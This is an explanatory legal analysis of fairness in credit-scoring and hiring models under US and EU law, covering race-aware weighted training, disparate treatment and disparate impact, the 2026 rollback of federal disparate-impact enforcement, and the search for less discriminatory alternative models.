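In the United States, a lender may not set different cut-offs for Black and White applicants or use an applicant's race as an input to its model. No court has decided whether a lender may weight the two groups' errors differently in training and then use a model that does not take race as an input. European law is similar, but it also regulates when developers may use sensitive data to correct bias.

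### Three practices in one lending case

Suppose a lender offers personal loans to anyone whose predicted chance of delinquency is below 52%. Black borrowers make up 20% of its past customers, and a credit score of 650 is equally common in both groups. As before, 61% of Black and 47% of White borrowers with that score became delinquent. The lender could treat two applicants with a score of 650 in any of these ways:

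| Practice | Prediction for Black applicant | Prediction for White applicant | Who gets a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (λ = 0.2) | 49.8% | 49.8% | Both |
| Weighted training (λ = 0.5) | 54% | 54% | Neither |
| Race as an input | 61% | 47% | Only the White applicant |
| Ordinary training, with cut-offs of 55% for Black and 45% for White applicants | 49.8% | 49.8% | Only the Black applicant |

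Weighted training uses the race of past borrowers but not the race of the applicant, so two applicants with the same file always get the same decision. If the model takes race as an input or each racial group has its own cut-off, the decision can depend on the applicant's race.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral policy that disproportionately harms one group without a good enough justification. A lender that relies on credit scores may cause a disparate impact without intending to.

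The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits disparate treatment in credit, and Title VII prohibits it in employment. This rules out using race as an input or setting separate cut-offs by race, even if doing so would make predictions more accurate. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that an employer could not make women pay more into a pension fund than men, even though women live longer on average.

Age is an exception in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets lenders use age in a credit-scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound", although they may not count old age against an applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the Act's regulations, discusses this exception in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that took effect in July.

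Title VII also specifically bans adjusting test results. Government employment offices used to report scores on an aptitude test as percentiles within each racial group. Congress ended this in 1991 by prohibiting employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race or sex. An employer that weights groups when training a model could argue that it is building a different test and altering nobody's result, but no court has decided whether that argument works.

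### Is race-aware training disparate treatment?

Defenders of weighted training point out that the finished model treats applicants of every race alike. They also cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters after seeing that White candidates did better. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of all races. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in 2022 that many race-aware ways of building a model are also lawful and don't amount to racial preferences.

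Critics can reply that a designer who retrains a model after seeing each group's results is doing what New Haven did, although the firefighters had already taken the exam and the lender's future applicants have not yet applied. Their better argument is that the weights can treat borrowers differently solely because of race. Every past borrower's record counts equally at λ = 0.2, and the lender needs no racial labels, but at λ = 0.5 a Black borrower's record counts four times as much as a White borrower's. A White applicant with a score of 650 could then say that the lender would have approved the loan if it had not weighted people by race.

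The lender could answer that the same is true of a Black applicant with that score, and that weighting an old record takes nothing from the person it describes. So the dispute is whether the law protects people only from being treated differently when they apply, or also from a rule that applies to everyone but was chosen for racial reasons.

The new lending rule partly supports the critics. According to the CFPB, neutral criteria are unlawful if they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender intends them to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis, so wanting to help a disadvantaged group is no defence. A lender that raises λ to approve more Black applicants is at greater legal risk than one that raises it to predict their repayment more accurately, though a court might count more accurate predictions as an advantage too.

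Some methods are harder to defend than weighting. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley showed in 2018 that a model trained to equalise hiring rates between men and women could start to favour long hair, which was irrelevant to the job. This helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women. Training with a trade-off weight optimises only accuracy and sets no target for hiring or approval rates, so the model should be less likely to do this.

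### The Harvard ruling

In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public bodies, and on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which binds organisations that receive federal money. The ruling therefore bears most directly on designers such as courts and public hospitals. It did not address lending, algorithms or disparate impact.

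The CFPB nevertheless cited the admissions case to support the view that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders into unconstitutional racial balancing. Opponents replied that credit, unlike a university place, is not zero-sum. Their reply holds for a lender that approves everybody below a fixed cut-off, but not for one with a fixed number of loans. Accuracy on the Pareto frontier is also closer to university admissions, because one group can gain only if the other loses.

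A dispute over a selective public high school in Virginia is a closer comparison for weighted training. The school board had adopted admission criteria that ignored race, partly to make the school more diverse. A federal appeals court upheld the criteria, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. That refusal sets no precedent, so whether such criteria are lawful is still an open question.

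### Disparate-impact enforcement in late 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that the Justice Department removed this liability from its Title VI regulations that December. The Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

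In lending, the new rule deleted the "effects test", the old regulation's name for disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already told Congress it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing such claims.

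*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reported a June opinion in which the Justice Department concluded that employers should be liable only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. By October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was close to withdrawing its disparate impact guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

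Agencies can stop bringing cases, but they cannot repeal statutes or overrule courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers it. Mortgage lenders therefore still face such claims, but the Act does not cover personal loans, credit cards or most car loans, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to remove its regulation on these claims and still described this as a proposal in August.

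For the lender in the example, which makes personal loans, the main federal question is whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. The CFPB argues that it does not, because the Act contains no phrase about effects like the Fair Housing Act's "otherwise make unavailable". Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. They also note that punitive damages under the Act depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Two appeals courts have found in brief rulings that the Act covers disparate impact, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those rulings on other grounds. Two other appeals courts have assumed that the Act covers it without deciding.

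The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development group sued over the CFPB's new fair lending rule on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such suit.

State law can also apply to personal loans. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A national lender therefore can't safely ignore disparate impact, even if no federal agency is likely to raise it.

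### The search for a less discriminatory model

A disparate-impact case traditionally has three steps. The person suing shows that a policy causes a significant disparity. The lender or employer shows that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

Suppose the lender uses model A and could switch to either of two others. White people make up 80% of applicants:

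| Model | Black group's risk | White group's risk | Average risk | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in use) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.168 | 45% | 60% |
| B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.164 | 50% | 60% |
| C | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.178 | 52% | 58% |

B and C are on the Pareto frontier, and A is not, because B dominates it. Switching from A to B moves the lender onto the frontier. It makes predictions more accurate for Black applicants and no less accurate for White applicants, so the lender would struggle to explain why it needs A. Switching from B to C moves the lender along the frontier. It narrows the gap in approval rates further, but predictions become less accurate for White applicants and on average.

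Whether a court could require the lender to adopt C depends on how well an alternative must serve the lender's business. The old lending regulation allowed a practice if means with a less disparate impact could not reasonably meet the business need "as well". According to Knappenberger, the Justice Department's opinion on employment would require an alternative to be equally effective. If effectiveness means average accuracy, C fails that test. Under that test, a court could never require a lender that already has the lowest possible average risk to move along the frontier, because every other point would be less accurate on average. A court that accepted a small loss of accuracy could require such a move, but no court has decided how much loss is acceptable for a predictive model.

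Under the traditional steps, the person suing has to produce an alternative, so the lender has no direct duty to search for one. But outsiders rarely have the data to find one. Emily Black and others argued in 2024 that, given model multiplicity, companies should have a legal duty to search. Cofone adds that the idea of a general trade-off between fairness and accuracy is convenient for organisations that want to resist fairness measures. In the example, a lender that had never looked for B might sincerely believe that any fairer model would be less accurate.

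New Jersey may have gone further with a rule it adopted in December 2025, which the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block in September. According to the complaint, as described by Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, housing and mortgage businesses must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The association argues that the safest way to comply is to make race-conscious choices, and that federal law forbids such choices. No judge had ruled when Romero's report appeared.

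That objection is weak against a switch from A to B, which the lender can justify by accuracy alone. It is stronger against a switch from B to C, which makes sense only if the lender gives extra weight to errors on Black applicants or to their approvals. The hard case is a choice between two models with the same average accuracy but different approval gaps. Choosing the model with the smaller gap does not hurt the business, but the lender would be choosing it because of race.

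Searching also requires racial data, which US lenders generally may not collect for personal loans, so they have to infer it. Some asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still infer race to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

### European Union law

In EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU directives apply both concepts to race and sex discrimination in employment and in services such as loans.

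Under EU law, better predictions do not generally justify direct discrimination. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers use statistics to charge men and women different premiums. A European lender that used race as an input or set separate cut-offs by race would therefore face much the same risk as an American one. The rules on indirect discrimination help people who challenge a model, because once they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the lender has to prove that its practice is justified. It could hardly argue that model A is necessary when model B is available.

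EU law also lets member states adopt positive action, meaning measures to prevent or make up for a group's disadvantages. In cases on hiring and promotion, the Court of Justice has rejected automatic preferences for women but accepted a preference between equally qualified candidates if the employer also considers each candidate individually. A private lender can't assume that this permission covers a λ it chooses itself. The Court has not decided whether weighted training is direct discrimination, lawful positive action or neither.

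Data protection law separately restricts the use of sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and hiring tools. They may use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not pass it to others, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

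In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, where necessary and proportionate. It also proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The requirements for credit scoring and hiring would then apply from December 2027 at the latest.

The exception allows a developer to use the data, but it does not make every correction lawful. A lender could lawfully use ethnic labels to discover that its model predicts badly for one group, and then break equality law by giving that group a different cut-off. It is also unclear whether every change in λ counts as correcting bias. The Act covers biases that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, or that lead to illegal discrimination. A lender that raises λ only because it thinks errors harm one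 group more may not be correcting such a bias.
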